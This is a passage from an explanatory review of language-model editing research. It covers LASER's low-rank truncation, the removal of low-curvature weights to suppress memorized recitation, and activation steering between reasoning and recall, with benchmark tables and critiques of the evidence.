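| "northern" | 0.021 | 0.046 | 2.2 |

Because probabilities add up to 1, suppressing "the" and "a" alone would raise the probability of every other word by the same factor. But the probability of "Spain" rose almost fourfold, while those of "southern" and "northern" only about doubled, so truncation also moved the model toward the name of the country. Suppressing those two words alone would have raised "Spain" to about 0.18, which accounts for a little under half of its increase.

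However, the full model could also produce the fact. When allowed to continue, it wrote that Madrid is located in the north of Spain, while the truncated model wrote that it is located in Spain. Madrid is in the center of the country, so the full model's longer answer was less accurate. Chen and colleagues note that a better prompt makes truncation unnecessary here, because the full model predicts "Spain" after "Madrid is located in the country of". Their only objection is that a longer prompt takes more compute.

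On 100 sentences like the one about John and Mary, truncation raised the probability of the right name from 2.3 times that of "the" to 12.3 times, measured at step 14,000 of Pythia's training. Copies of the model saved earlier in training show that it learned the two predictions in the same order as in the artificial task. Pythia was predicting "the" after about 10 steps but began to prefer the right name only after about 2,000. This supports the idea that the association is easier to learn, but doesn't show that the two predictions use separate parts of the model. For these sentences, the search chose a different layer from the one it chose for Madrid.

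### Worked examples and school math

The test closest to ordinary reasoning is GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The model sees some worked examples in the prompt, then writes out its own steps. Chen and colleagues kept 2% of the rank of a feed-forward matrix in layer 28 of Phi-3 and in layer 27 of the two Llama models, each of which has 32 layers.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
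|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0% | 72.2% | 78.2% | 82.7% |
| Phi-3, truncated | 66.1% | 74.4% | 77.0% | 82.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 50.0% | 57.6% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truncated | 46.1% | 50.7% | 55.9% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6% | 74.7% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, truncated | 73.6% | 75.6% | 77.7% | 77.0% |

Truncation raised all three models' scores when they were given one or two examples, but lowered them with four or eight. Eight is the standard number. The only large gain was ten points, for Phi-3 with one example, whereas giving the untruncated Phi-3 eight examples instead of one raised its score by almost 27 points.

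Chen and colleagues suggest that truncation may help by removing spurious word associations. But if it made the model better at arithmetic or at planning its steps, some of the benefit should remain with eight worked examples in the prompt. Such examples mainly show a model how to lay out a solution and where to put the answer, and truncation helped only when the prompt contained little of this guidance. It may therefore have helped the model format its answers instead. Counting the answers that the scoring program couldn't read, before and after truncation, would help to decide between the two explanations. So would searching for the best edit with eight examples in the prompt.

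### Better reasoning or a better form of answer

The scoring rules of the original LASER experiments raise the same doubt. On CounterFact, GPT-J had to give its answer in a single token, so a reply beginning "the north of Spain" would count as wrong. Llama-2 could write up to ten tokens and got credit if the answer appeared anywhere in them. LASER raised GPT-J's score by 10.9 points and Llama-2's by 2.0.

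This can't be the whole explanation. RoBERTa was also limited to one token on CounterFact and gained only 2.0 points, while GPT-J gained 14.1 points on WikidataQA, where it could generate ten tokens. The WikidataQA result is the best evidence in the original paper that truncation does more than prevent an unhelpful first word, although a model that starts with "the" may never reach the answer even with ten tokens.

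Tasks with two fixed answers have a different weakness, because the score depends only on which answer gets the higher probability, however small both are. On the gender task, GPT-J's accuracy rose by 26.6 points while its average loss on the correct word worsened from 3.86 to 4.20, which corresponds to a drop in typical probability from about 2.1% to 1.5%. Truncation made the correct word less likely and the competing word even less likely. It may have corrected a general preference for one of the two words, which a user could also do by adding a constant to that word's score.

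There is a stronger hint of this in the epistemic reasoning task, which asks whether one sentence about what people believe follows from another. GPT-J and RoBERTa, two very different models, both scored exactly 37.1%. *Compress to Impress* (Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025) later raised GPT-J's score to 62.9% with a variant of LASER. GPT-J's two scores add up to 100%, as they would if it had given every question the same answer and truncation had switched it to the other one. Neither paper reports the individual answers, so this is only an inference. If it is right, Llama-2's largest gain in the original experiments, which brought it to 63.4% on this task, left it barely better than always giving the more common answer.

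Sreeram and colleagues, who include one of LASER's inventors, argue that the method works largely by adapting the model to a task's phrasing and answer style. They found that 100 examples are usually enough to choose an edit, and they attribute this to the phrasing and answer style being the same in every example. The finding fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, since 100 examples might be enough to detect a large improvement of any kind. On FEVER, choosing the edit with only 100 examples lost almost the entire gain, with accuracy of 50.4% instead of 56.2%.

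They also split a matrix into blocks of rows and truncated each block separately. With a full search, this raised GPT-J's average gain over the eight tasks from 8.2 to 11.9 points. Most of the difference comes from the epistemic task, since the averages without it are 9.2 and 9.9 points. Ordinary LASER also reached 62.6% on that task when the researchers used 100 random questions to choose the edit, so the blocks are not needed to explain the jump there.

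Another indirect hint comes from *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025), which reduced the rank of Llama-2-70B's activations instead of its weights. Keeping only one or two components sometimes helped on tasks with two possible answers, but it lowered accuracy at every layer on a task with six. A single direction can separate two labels, so severe truncation can preserve the choice between them while deleting much else that the model computes.

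### Attention for reasoning, feed-forward layers for associations?

It is partly true by construction that attention does the reasoning in a transformer and the feed-forward layers store the associations. A prediction that combines distant words has to use attention, whereas a feed-forward layer can learn without it that "the" often follows "to". In the artificial task, Chen and colleagues also found that models with a smaller share of their parameters in feed-forward layers were worse at learning word-pair statistics (in this task, character pairs).

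But a feed-forward layer in a real model takes its input from a residual stream to which attention has already added information from earlier words, so it can also take part in reasoning. Chen and colleagues count "Madrid is located in Spain" as reasoning, yet much of the research they cite places factual knowledge in feed-forward layers. In LASER, the large components that remain after truncation presumably help to supply the fact. If so, the fact and the word association come from different components of one matrix, or from different layers, and attention may have little to do with the difference. Removing feed-forward components also does not always favor facts, since deleting weights by loss curvature, the subject of the next section, tends to damage factual knowledge.

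Later experiments don't support a strict division either. *TensorLLM* (2025) compressed the attention weights and left the feed-forward layers unchanged, and accuracy rose for all three models on all four data sets. If compressing attention also helps, the benefit of truncation can't come only from weakening associations stored in feed-forward layers.

*Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming* (2026) tested recent models trained to reason at length. When equal numbers of parameters were removed, trimming the feed-forward layers preserved more accuracy than pruning attention, which fits the proposed division. But removing whole feed-forward layers resulted in an average accuracy of 8.8%, compared with 58.8% for trimming them. These models evidently need their feed-forward layers to reason, although the layers can be somewhat narrower.

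Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, reversed LASER by deleting the largest 1% of singular components in selected layers of four models and keeping the small ones. The models kept between 42% and 89% of their original scores on five reasoning tests. In all 20 combinations of model and test, this did more damage than the average of five edits that used random directions of matching size, and the difference was statistically significant in 18. Attention and feed-forward matrices both contributed to the damage. The largest components in both kinds of layer therefore matter for these tests, which agrees with LASER's practice of keeping them but doesn't show that the small components hold shortcuts.

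Random controls like these are important because any large change to a matrix can affect accuracy. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) applied low-rank truncation to Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three multiple-choice tests and compared it with other changes of the same size. Truncation lowered accuracy more than every control in only 2 of 12 settings. That experiment measured harm, whereas LASER looks for the edit that helps most, but the same kind of control would suit LASER. Researchers could try as many random edits of equal size as LASER tries truncations, choose the best on the same 20% of questions, and measure how much of LASER's gain exceeds the gain from that random edit.

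Few studies seem to have directly replicated LASER's gains on current models. Sreeram and colleagues worked with GPT-J and RoBERTa, which were already old, and other extensions, such as *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026), mainly aim to make models smaller. A convincing replication would use prompts that already specify the form of the answer, and questions for which the common word association and the passage point to different answers of the same type. Suppressing "the" would not then be enough to raise the score.

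## Removing low-curvature weights to suppress memorization

LASER ranks the components of a weight matrix by size, but a component's size may not reflect how much text it matters for. In October 2025, Jack Merullo and three colleagues instead kept the components that affect a model's predictions across many pieces of text and deleted those that matter for only a few. They wanted to stop language models from reciting their training text without damaging their ability to reason.

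A recited passage is one particular sequence from the training text, whereas the word associations that LASER may weaken occur in millions of different sentences. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, Goodfire's own summary of the work, connects it to AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's suggestion that models might do better with less knowledge. He would like to remove some of what a model knows and keep what he calls its "cognitive core".

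### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

If the weights move a small distance t from their trained values, the loss rises by roughly ½ct², where c is the curvature in the direction of the move. When curvature is high, even a small move raises the loss a lot. Earlier studies had found high curvature for individual memorized examples. A model can reproduce a passage exactly only if certain weights have precise values, so a small change to them introduces errors. Such a change usually doesn't disrupt predictions based on general patterns.

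A direction in the weights that has high curvature for one memorized passage can have low curvature when averaged over many passages. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 passages and one direction matters only for a single memorized passage, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the rest. Its average curvature is 0.1. Another direction helps the model copy names from earlier in the text and has a curvature of 1 for every passage, so its average is 1. The first direction is 100 times sharper than the second for the memorized passage but ten times flatter on average. Other memorized passages don't raise the first direction's average if they depend on different directions.

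Deleting the weight directions along which the loss is flat on average should therefore remove much of the model's ability to recite memorized text, but little of what it uses across many passages. It should also damage any skill the model seldom needs, even one that doesn't involve memorization.

### From curvature to a mask

A matrix with 10,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 40 million weights. Fully describing its curvature requires a number for every pair of weights, or 1.6 quadrillion numbers. Merullo and colleagues instead used K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 as part of a faster way to train networks.

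For each token, let a be the activations that enter the matrix W, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's outputs. The gradient for a single weight is one entry of g times one entry of a. K-FAC averages the two separately:

A = E[aaᵀ], G = E[ggᵀ], and F ≈ G ⊗ A.

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights and is used to estimate curvature. E is the average over many tokens, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of G by every entry of A. In the example, G has only 100 million entries and A has only 16 million. To compute g, the researchers draw the next token from the model's own predictions, so this step needs no labels or list of memorized passages.

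The eigenvectors of A are the separate directions along which the incoming activations vary, and each eigenvalue μⱼ gives the average squared activation along one of them. The eigenvectors of G and their eigenvalues λᵢ do the same for the gradients. With the eigenvectors as the columns of U_A and U_G, one can rewrite W as

C = U_Gᵀ W U_A.

The entry Cᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from input direction j to output direction i. Its estimated curvature, which the researchers call its curvature mass, is λᵢμⱼ. This is high when activations along the input direction are often large and the loss is often sensitive to the output direction. The method sorts the entries by λᵢμⱼ and keeps the top ones until they make up a chosen share of the total. These get a 1 in the mask M and the others get a 0. The edited matrix is

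W_new = U_G (C ⊙ M) U_Aᵀ,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If the λs are 8 and 2 and the μs are 5 and 1, the four products are 40, 10, 8 and 2, and their total is 60. Keeping 60% of the curvature then means keeping only the largest entry, since 40 is already more than 36. A setting of 60% can therefore delete far more than 40% of the entries.

K-FAC simplifies the calculation by treating inputs and gradients as independent. Suppose that input direction 1 always occurs with output direction 1, input direction 2 always occurs with output direction 2, and each pair occurs half of the time. K-FAC gives all four combinations the same curvature, including the two that never occur. A memorized passage that depends on an unusual combination of common directions could escape deletion because K-FAC overestimates that combination's curvature.

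The ranking also doesn't account for the size of the deleted weight. Setting Cᵢⱼ to zero raises the loss by an estimated ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ², which can be considerable even when the curvature λᵢμⱼ is low. In *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a project to reproduce the work on a smaller model, an independent programmer plans to compare the original ranking with λᵢμⱼ|Cᵢⱼ|², but has reported no results.

### How much the edited model still recites

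The main tests used OLMo-2 7B. The researchers collected 1,000 passages from its training text that the model could continue exactly for dozens of tokens. They used half to choose settings and half for testing. They also collected 512 historical quotations whose last eight tokens the model could complete, and used these only for testing. In layers 23 to 25, the edit kept 60% of the curvature in the two feed-forward matrices that lead into the hidden neurons.

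They compared the edit with two other methods, BalancedSubnet and low-rank truncation. BalancedSubnet learns a mask over individual feed-forward weights, with a loss that raises the error on a list of memorized passages and keeps it low on other text. They applied low-rank truncation, the operation LASER uses, to layer 21. The table gives the share of passages that each model still reproduced exactly and its perplexity on other text.

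| Method | 7B: training text | 7B: quotations | 7B: perplexity | 1B: quotations | 1B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| Low-rank truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 | 39.6% | 26.94 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 | 27.7% | 26.53 |

BalancedSubnet suppressed memorization well on passages like those in its list but much less well on the quotations. It also damaged the model's writing. The model soon began repeating the word "measure" after many memorized prompts, and even after "The opposite of up is". After the curvature edit, the model usually wrote something plausible. For example, given the opening of the first Harry Potter book, it moved Privet Drive to London and then returned to the original sentence.

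On the 7B model, the curvature edit was hardly better than truncation. Their results differed by about seven of the 512 quotations, and truncation had slightly lower perplexity. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage when the researchers also counted near-exact recitation (23.8% against 30.4%), and it had a clearer advantage on the 1B model. But if deleting small singular components suppresses recitation almost as well, the edit's success is only modest evidence that curvature is what distinguishes memorized text.

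The ranking needs no memorized examples, but the researchers used some to choose the layers. They tried combinations of up to three layers, and shares of curvature from 60% to 90%, and checked the results against known memorized passages. Goodfire acknowledges this and hopes that statistics of the data can eventually replace those examples. The quotations are a fairer test because they were not used in the search.

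Some memorized text could still be recovered. When the researchers shifted the position of the prompts, the edited model recited an average of 13.3 tokens exactly, up from 6.6. They don't claim to have removed memories completely, and they expect some to return if the model is trained further. The model could also still continue the preamble to the US Constitution. The preamble appears in many documents, so it isn't specific to one training example, and by the averaging argument the directions that support it may not be flat.

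### Images with deliberately wrong labels

A language model that stops reciting a passage usually has no correct answer to give instead. To test whether removing a memory reveals a better solution, Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer (an image classifier built like a language model) on ImageNet with random labels for 10% of the images. Each mislabeled image is a conflict example, and the memorized label is the shortcut.

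| | Memorized wrong label | True label of the same images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Low-rank truncation | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Curvature edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

After the edit, the classifier gave the true label for two-thirds of the mislabeled images, nearly matching its accuracy on new images. If the edit had only destroyed the memorized labels, the classifier would have chosen roughly at random among ImageNet's many categories. This is stronger evidence than the language-model results that a general solution was already present and that memorization was hiding it. The curvature-based edit also beat truncation more clearly here.

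The researchers trained versions of the network with different amounts of weight decay, which keeps weights small. Stronger weight decay tended to separate memorized from ordinary images more sharply along the curvature scale, with a jump at around 0.3, the standard setting they used for the main test.

### What the edited language model can still do

Merullo and colleagues then ran the edited OLMo-2 7B on standard benchmarks. Closed-book questions require the model to answer from memory, while open-book questions come with a text that contains the answer.

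| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy kept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions: 76.4% to 81.2% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% | TriviaQA with an article: 76.0% to 72.0% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% | TriviaQA without an article: 78.0% to 64.8% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K: 67.5% to 44.7% |
| Recitation | 3–16% | Training text: 99.9% to 3.4% |

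On one GSM8K problem, the edited model reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic error. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models both correctly calculated 80 and 160 and wrote the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but the original model answered 260 and the edited model answered 220.

Goodfire infers from this and similar cases that most of the lost accuracy on math problems comes from arithmetic errors. Other results fit this explanation, as accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6% on a test of multistep arithmetic and from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects, but hardly changed on computer science questions. However, the researchers note that the edited model's solutions don't always follow the original ones so closely. Letting the edited model use a calculator would show how much of the loss is due to arithmetic.

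BalancedSubnet is a useful control because it raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, yet accuracy stayed much closer to the original scores, at 61.0% on GSM8K and 76.6% on closed-book TriviaQA. Higher perplexity alone therefore doesn't explain the curvature edit's damage to arithmetic and factual recall. But math may be fragile under many kinds of cuts to feed-forward layers. In *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025), narrowing these layers in Llama-3.2 models steadily lowered GSM8K scores, while some other abilities held up or improved.

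The logic results are weaker than they look, partly because the share of accuracy kept means little when the model was already guessing. On a task that tracks three shuffled objects, accuracy rose from 34.8% to 37.2%, where guessing would score 33%. With seven objects, it rose from 15.2% to 16.8%, against 14% for guessing. The "web of lies" task, which asks whether a person is telling the truth, is more informative because the model could already do it. Accuracy on that task went from 82.4% to 82.8%.

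These tasks belong to BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 tests on which average accuracy fell from 49.9% to 47.5%. If multistep arithmetic and object counting are excluded, the drop is only about one point. The results support the claim that most non-numerical abilities survive, but they provide little evidence that reasoning improved. The largest gain was 4.8 points, on Boolean expressions. Scores on that test come in steps of 0.4 points, which suggests it has 250 questions, so the gain is about a dozen more correct answers.

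Merullo and colleagues give one of those answers as an example of an error that the edit corrected. The expression is "False or not (True) and False", which is false. The rules in the model's own answer put "not" first, then "and", then "or". The original and edited models both wrongly grouped "False or not (True)" and then wrongly evaluated that group as true. The original model joined the group to the final "False" with "or" and answered "True". The edited model joined them with "and" and answered "False", which is correct despite the two earlier mistakes.

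Removing low-curvature weights barely changed accuracy on common factual relations, such as a country and its largest city, but accuracy on companies and their chief executives fell by 78% of its original level. The averaging argument implies this pattern, because more training passages depend on common facts. The frequency ranking is only approximate because it came from an older OLMo model trained on different data.

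### Memorized, or only rarely used

Merullo and colleagues describe a spectrum with logic at one end, recitation at the other and a mostly smooth decline between them. Gülen (2025), in *New research shows AI logic survives even when its memory is erased*, describes memorization and reasoning as "pathways" with a "clear separation" between them, but the figures in that article fit the spectrum better. In layer 22, the flattest half of the components responded 23% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. Both kinds of text apparently use both groups of components, so the edit changes how much each group contributes rather than shutting off a separate pathway.

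The activations also help explain which tasks the edit harms. Memorized text activated the flat components about 1.6 times as strongly as open-book science questions did, and accuracy on those questions held up after the edit. The model relied on the flat components more for simple sums than for ordinary text, and its accuracy on sums fell.

These results don't show that the model had memorized its sums. It may have stored the answers to many small additions, much as people learn multiplication tables. Or it may have a precise adding mechanism that has low curvature on average because most text contains nothing to add. Merullo and colleagues mention both possibilities. Comparing short sums, which a model could have memorized, with longer ones, which it could not, could help distinguish them, provided that the unedited model can do both.

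The edited model kept most of its accuracy when it had an article to consult, which is encouraging for Karpathy's proposal of a cognitive core that looks facts up. But such a core would presumably include calculation, which the edit damaged more than it damaged factual knowledge.

### Tests in smaller networks

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, applied the procedure to networks small enough for them to compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly, without K-FAC. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels. When they kept only about 45 of the most curved directions in the first layer, accuracy on photographs stayed near its maximum, but the network recognized fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, no cutoff separated performance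 on photographs from performance on noise images. These results support the basic effect and show why the choice of layer matters.

In another experiment, they gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. When they computed curvature from correctly labeled images alone, keeping the most curved directions throughout the network favored the correct labels. When they used a sample of all the training data, the separation between correct and wrong labels remained in some layers but broke down for the network as a whole. The best results thus required knowing which labels were correct, and that knowledge would also be enough to train a better network.

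Some results don't fit the simple account in which each memorized item has its own direction. In the noise experiment, photographs contributed mostly to the curved directions and noise images to the flat ones, as expected. But in the experiment with wrong labels, correctly and incorrectly labeled images contributed in the same proportion across the whole range of curvature. When the researchers removed the nine directions most important to a single noise image, accuracy on the whole set of noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%, so those memories shared weights.

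A test with small transformers is closer to reasoning from a prompt. Each prompt contained examples of a linear rule, y = w·x, and the model had to infer w and predict the next y. When the training data contained few rules, the models first learned to infer new rules, then lost much of that ability as they memorized the training rules. Keeping only the highest-curvature weight directions in the middle feed-forward layer recovered about half of the lost ability. The same edit to the attention layer only made predictions worse.

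Bernstein and colleagues also analyze a linear model that shows what such an edit can cost. Each example has r features that help predict the label and d "barcode" features, which are random numbers that identify the example but carry no information about the label. Some of the n training labels are wrong, and the model uses the barcodes to fit them. Deleting the barcode weights after training lowers the expected squared error on new examples by

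σ² · d / (n − r − d − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. With r = 10, d = 500 and n = 1,011, the improvement equals σ². With n = 10,011, it is only about 5% of σ².

This formula assumes that the barcode features are known, but an edit based on curvature has to find them from the data. If the barcode features have a variance of 1, a useful feature is hard to distinguish from them when its variance is below 1 + √(d/(n − r)), which is about 1.7 in the smaller example. Deleting the flat directions then removes that feature along with the noise, and deleting nothing is better if few labels are wrong. Rare facts and precise arithmetic could be useful features of this kind, although the model doesn't show that they are.

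Curvature also seems more useful for describing memorization in general than for identifying particular memories. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured curvature in image generators with respect to the images instead of the weights. Average curvature rose as the generators began to copy their training images, but curvature at a single image did not predict how often they copied it.

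None of these experiments repeats the tests on OLMo, and no independent replication on another large language model seems to have appeared yet. Bernstein and colleagues warn that the differences between layers may change in larger models.

### Why LASER gained facts and this edit lost them

LASER helped GPT-J complete rare facts, whereas the curvature edit harmed rare facts the most. The two results are compatible because accuracy depends on whether the right answer scores higher than the alternatives. Suppose that after "Madrid is located in" a model gives "the" a score of 3, "Spain" 2 and "Portugal" 1. An edit that lowers "the" by 2 and "Spain" by 0.5 makes "Spain" the top answer, even though it has weakened the fact. Now suppose that the question already rules out generic words, and that the right answer scores 2 while another answer of the same type scores 1.7. Lowering only the right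 answer's score by 0.5 makes the model wrong.

GPT-J gave many generic answers before it was edited, so removing generic words could help it. The unedited OLMo model already answered 78.0% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so the same removal could improve its answers much less and risked losing more facts.

The two groups also chose their edits for different purposes. Sharma and colleagues chose a truncation for each task, so on a factual task they would have rejected one that damaged recall of facts. Merullo and colleagues chose their edit to suppress recitation, then applied it unchanged to every benchmark. Their benchmark tables omit the truncated version of OLMo, so they don't allow a direct comparison on the same questions.

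The two rankings may also treat common words differently. Predicting "the" after a preposition helps with much text, so the weights behind it should have high average curvature, and the curvature edit should keep them. Truncation can remove them if they lie in small singular components. Merullo and colleagues saw a hint of this in sample outputs. Truncation occasionally produced odd text, a known side effect that can include missing function words, but they did not see this problem after the curvature edit.

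If that is right, the curvature edit is poorly suited to removing most of the shortcuts in the image and inference studies. Water backgrounds and word overlap help with so many training examples that the loss should curve sharply along the weights that encode them. The few conflict examples contribute little to the average. Deleting flat directions would then keep the shortcut and might remove what the network had learned from the conflict examples.

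## Adjusting internal directions: reasoning against recall, and validity against plausibility

Steering changes a model's activations rather than its weights. It can target a common shortcut that the curvature edit would probably leave in place. Researchers have used steering to push language models from recall toward reasoning, and to make them judge arguments by logic instead of believability.

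### Computing and applying a direction

The usual method is to run the model on two groups of prompts, average the activations of each group at one layer, and subtract. If h(x) is the residual stream at the last token of question x, the direction that separates reasoning questions from recall questions is

r = (average h over reasoning questions) − (average h over recall questions).

The last token is a convenient place to measure because the model has by then read the whole question and is about to answer. The subtraction cancels what the two groups share but keeps every average difference between them, so if the reasoning questions are also longer and contain more numbers, r will reflect length and numbers too.

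One can then add the direction, replacing h with h + αr, where α sets the strength and sign, or remove it by subtracting (h·r̂)r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. If a later layer computes w·h, adding the direction changes the result to w·h + α(w·r). This shifts it by the same amount for every input, much like moving a threshold. Removing the direction gives w·h − (h·r̂)(w·r̂), so an input's position along r̂ no longer affects the result. Removal is therefore a mask in rotated coordinates that multiplies the component along r̂ by 0. Other multipliers would weaken or strengthen that component.

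### Reasoning questions and recall questions

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that separates reasoning from recall in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took reasoning questions from GSM8K and MGSM, which has similar math problems translated into ten languages, and recall questions from PopQA, which asks for facts about people and things, and the humanities part of C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. They also split MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, into reasoning and recall questions by asking GPT-4o to score how much reasoning each one needs.

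They then added the direction to every token of a question at one layer. They used a positive α for reasoning questions and a negative α for recall questions, and tuned its size on separate validation questions. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after.

| Base model | MMLU-Pro, recall | PopQA | C-Eval | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 45.2 → 47.4 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 28.5 → 34.6 |
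| Gemma-2-9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 45.8 → 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 38.2 → 44.0 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 12.0 → 12.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 26.0 → 28.9 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 10.1 → 11.3 |

No score in the table gets worse, but that is partly because the researchers chose the sign to suit each kind of question. When they pushed the models toward recall, scores on math problems fell. Using the method on mixed questions would require knowing the type of each question first.

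The gains on math are small, averaging about two points on GSM8K. Gains on the two halves of MMLU-Pro average nearly eight points each, although the researchers adjusted the models in opposite directions for the two halves. Some of these gains may come from a change in how the models answer. The base models could write only 200 tokens, and OLMo-2-7B scored 11.5% on GSM8K, far below the 67.5% that Merullo and colleagues measured for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, possibly with a different version or prompt. But accuracy on the recall half rose steadily as α became more negative, so the sign of α seems to matter there.

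Hong and colleagues also collected 184 MMLU-Pro questions that Llama-3-8B got wrong and whose activations lay on the opposite side of the direction from the one their GPT-4o label indicated. Shifting the activations to the other side raised accuracy from 0% to 21%. Accuracy could not have fallen, since every original answer was wrong, and picking at random among the other nine options would have given about 11%.

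### Does the direction track reasoning or the look of a question?

The direction could be a detector for math. Hong and colleagues argue against this by showing that it separates reasoning questions from recall questions across subjects, languages and formats, including within MMLU-Pro. However, the MMLU-Pro labels depend on how a question looks. GPT-4o scored the questions under instructions to add 0.5 if a question contained numbers and to treat inference in the humanities as recall. One worked example, a legal question, scores 0.35 and so falls in the recall group, even though it needs several steps of reasoning according to its own explanation. Across MMLU-Pro questions, the rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and positions along the direction was 0.84 in Llama-3-8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B, but a detector for numbers might also correlate well with those scores.

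A direct check on a newer, smaller model points the same way. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared math problems with trivia questions in Qwen3-0.6B. In a first version of the data, prompt length alone identified the group with about 96.5% accuracy. After matching the groups for length, Nabi had 400 questions and tried three ways to tell them apart:

| What the classifier sees | Accuracy |
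|---|---|
| Prompt length | 64.75% |
| Which words occur, and how often | 96.00% |
| Position along one direction in the model | 99.75% |

Sorting the questions by the direction produced about one mistake in 400, and sorting them by word counts produced about 16. Since vocabulary also nearly separates the groups, the direction's almost perfect separation is weak evidence about reasoning. Nabi therefore describes the direction as separating these task groups, not as a general axis of reasoning.

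Stronger evidence comes from GSM-Symbolic, which contains 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with numbers and other details changed. The subject and format stay the same, but a model can't have memorized the new versions. When Hong and colleagues pushed the models away from reasoning, accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and a slight push raised GSM8K accuracy a little. The researchers suspect the models had seen some GSM8K problems in training and were partly recalling the answers. If the direction only detected math, that alone would give no reason to expect this difference. But any disruption may lower accuracy more on unfamiliar problems, and pushing along random directions of the same length would test that.

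The direction can also change when the model is trained further. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained on math by reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's successful answers to practice problems. A direction newly computed for the second version separated the two groups almost as well as the old one had, but the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged 0.453 across layers, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. They still overlap much more than two random directions in this model's 1,024 dimensions, which would typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in size. Nabi did not train the second version or steer either model, so the comparison doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused the whole change or that the old direction would stop working.

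This matters for Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), who in *Reasoning or Memorization?* compute a similar direction once and keep it fixed throughout reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem. The method gives a bonus to answers on the reasoning side of the direction if they would change the model in a new way. It lowers the reward of answers on the recall side if they would change the model very differently from the reasoning answers. Qwen3-4B trained this way solved 83.0% of MATH500 problems on a single attempt, compared with 77.4% for ordinary training and 79.5% for the best competing method. The direction evidently provided a useful training signal, but a direction that tracked careful mathematical writing might have done so too.

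### Belief bias in syllogisms

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are C." A syllogism is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, whatever A, B and C stand for. Researchers can therefore make an argument valid or invalid, and its conclusion believable or not, while keeping the subject and format the same.

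Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, give an example of a valid but implausible argument: "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are blond." Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, give an invalid but plausible one: "No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. Therefore, some dogs are canines." All three statements in the second argument are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Replacing "canines" with "birds" would keep the premises true but make the conclusion false.

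Both are conflict examples, in which form is the core feature and plausibility is the shortcut. People make the same mistake, often accepting a bad argument because they believe its conclusion. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured the effect in ten models on syllogisms of all 64 types in their data. These are the accuracies of two of the models, first when they answered directly and then when they wrote out their reasoning:

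| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0% | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

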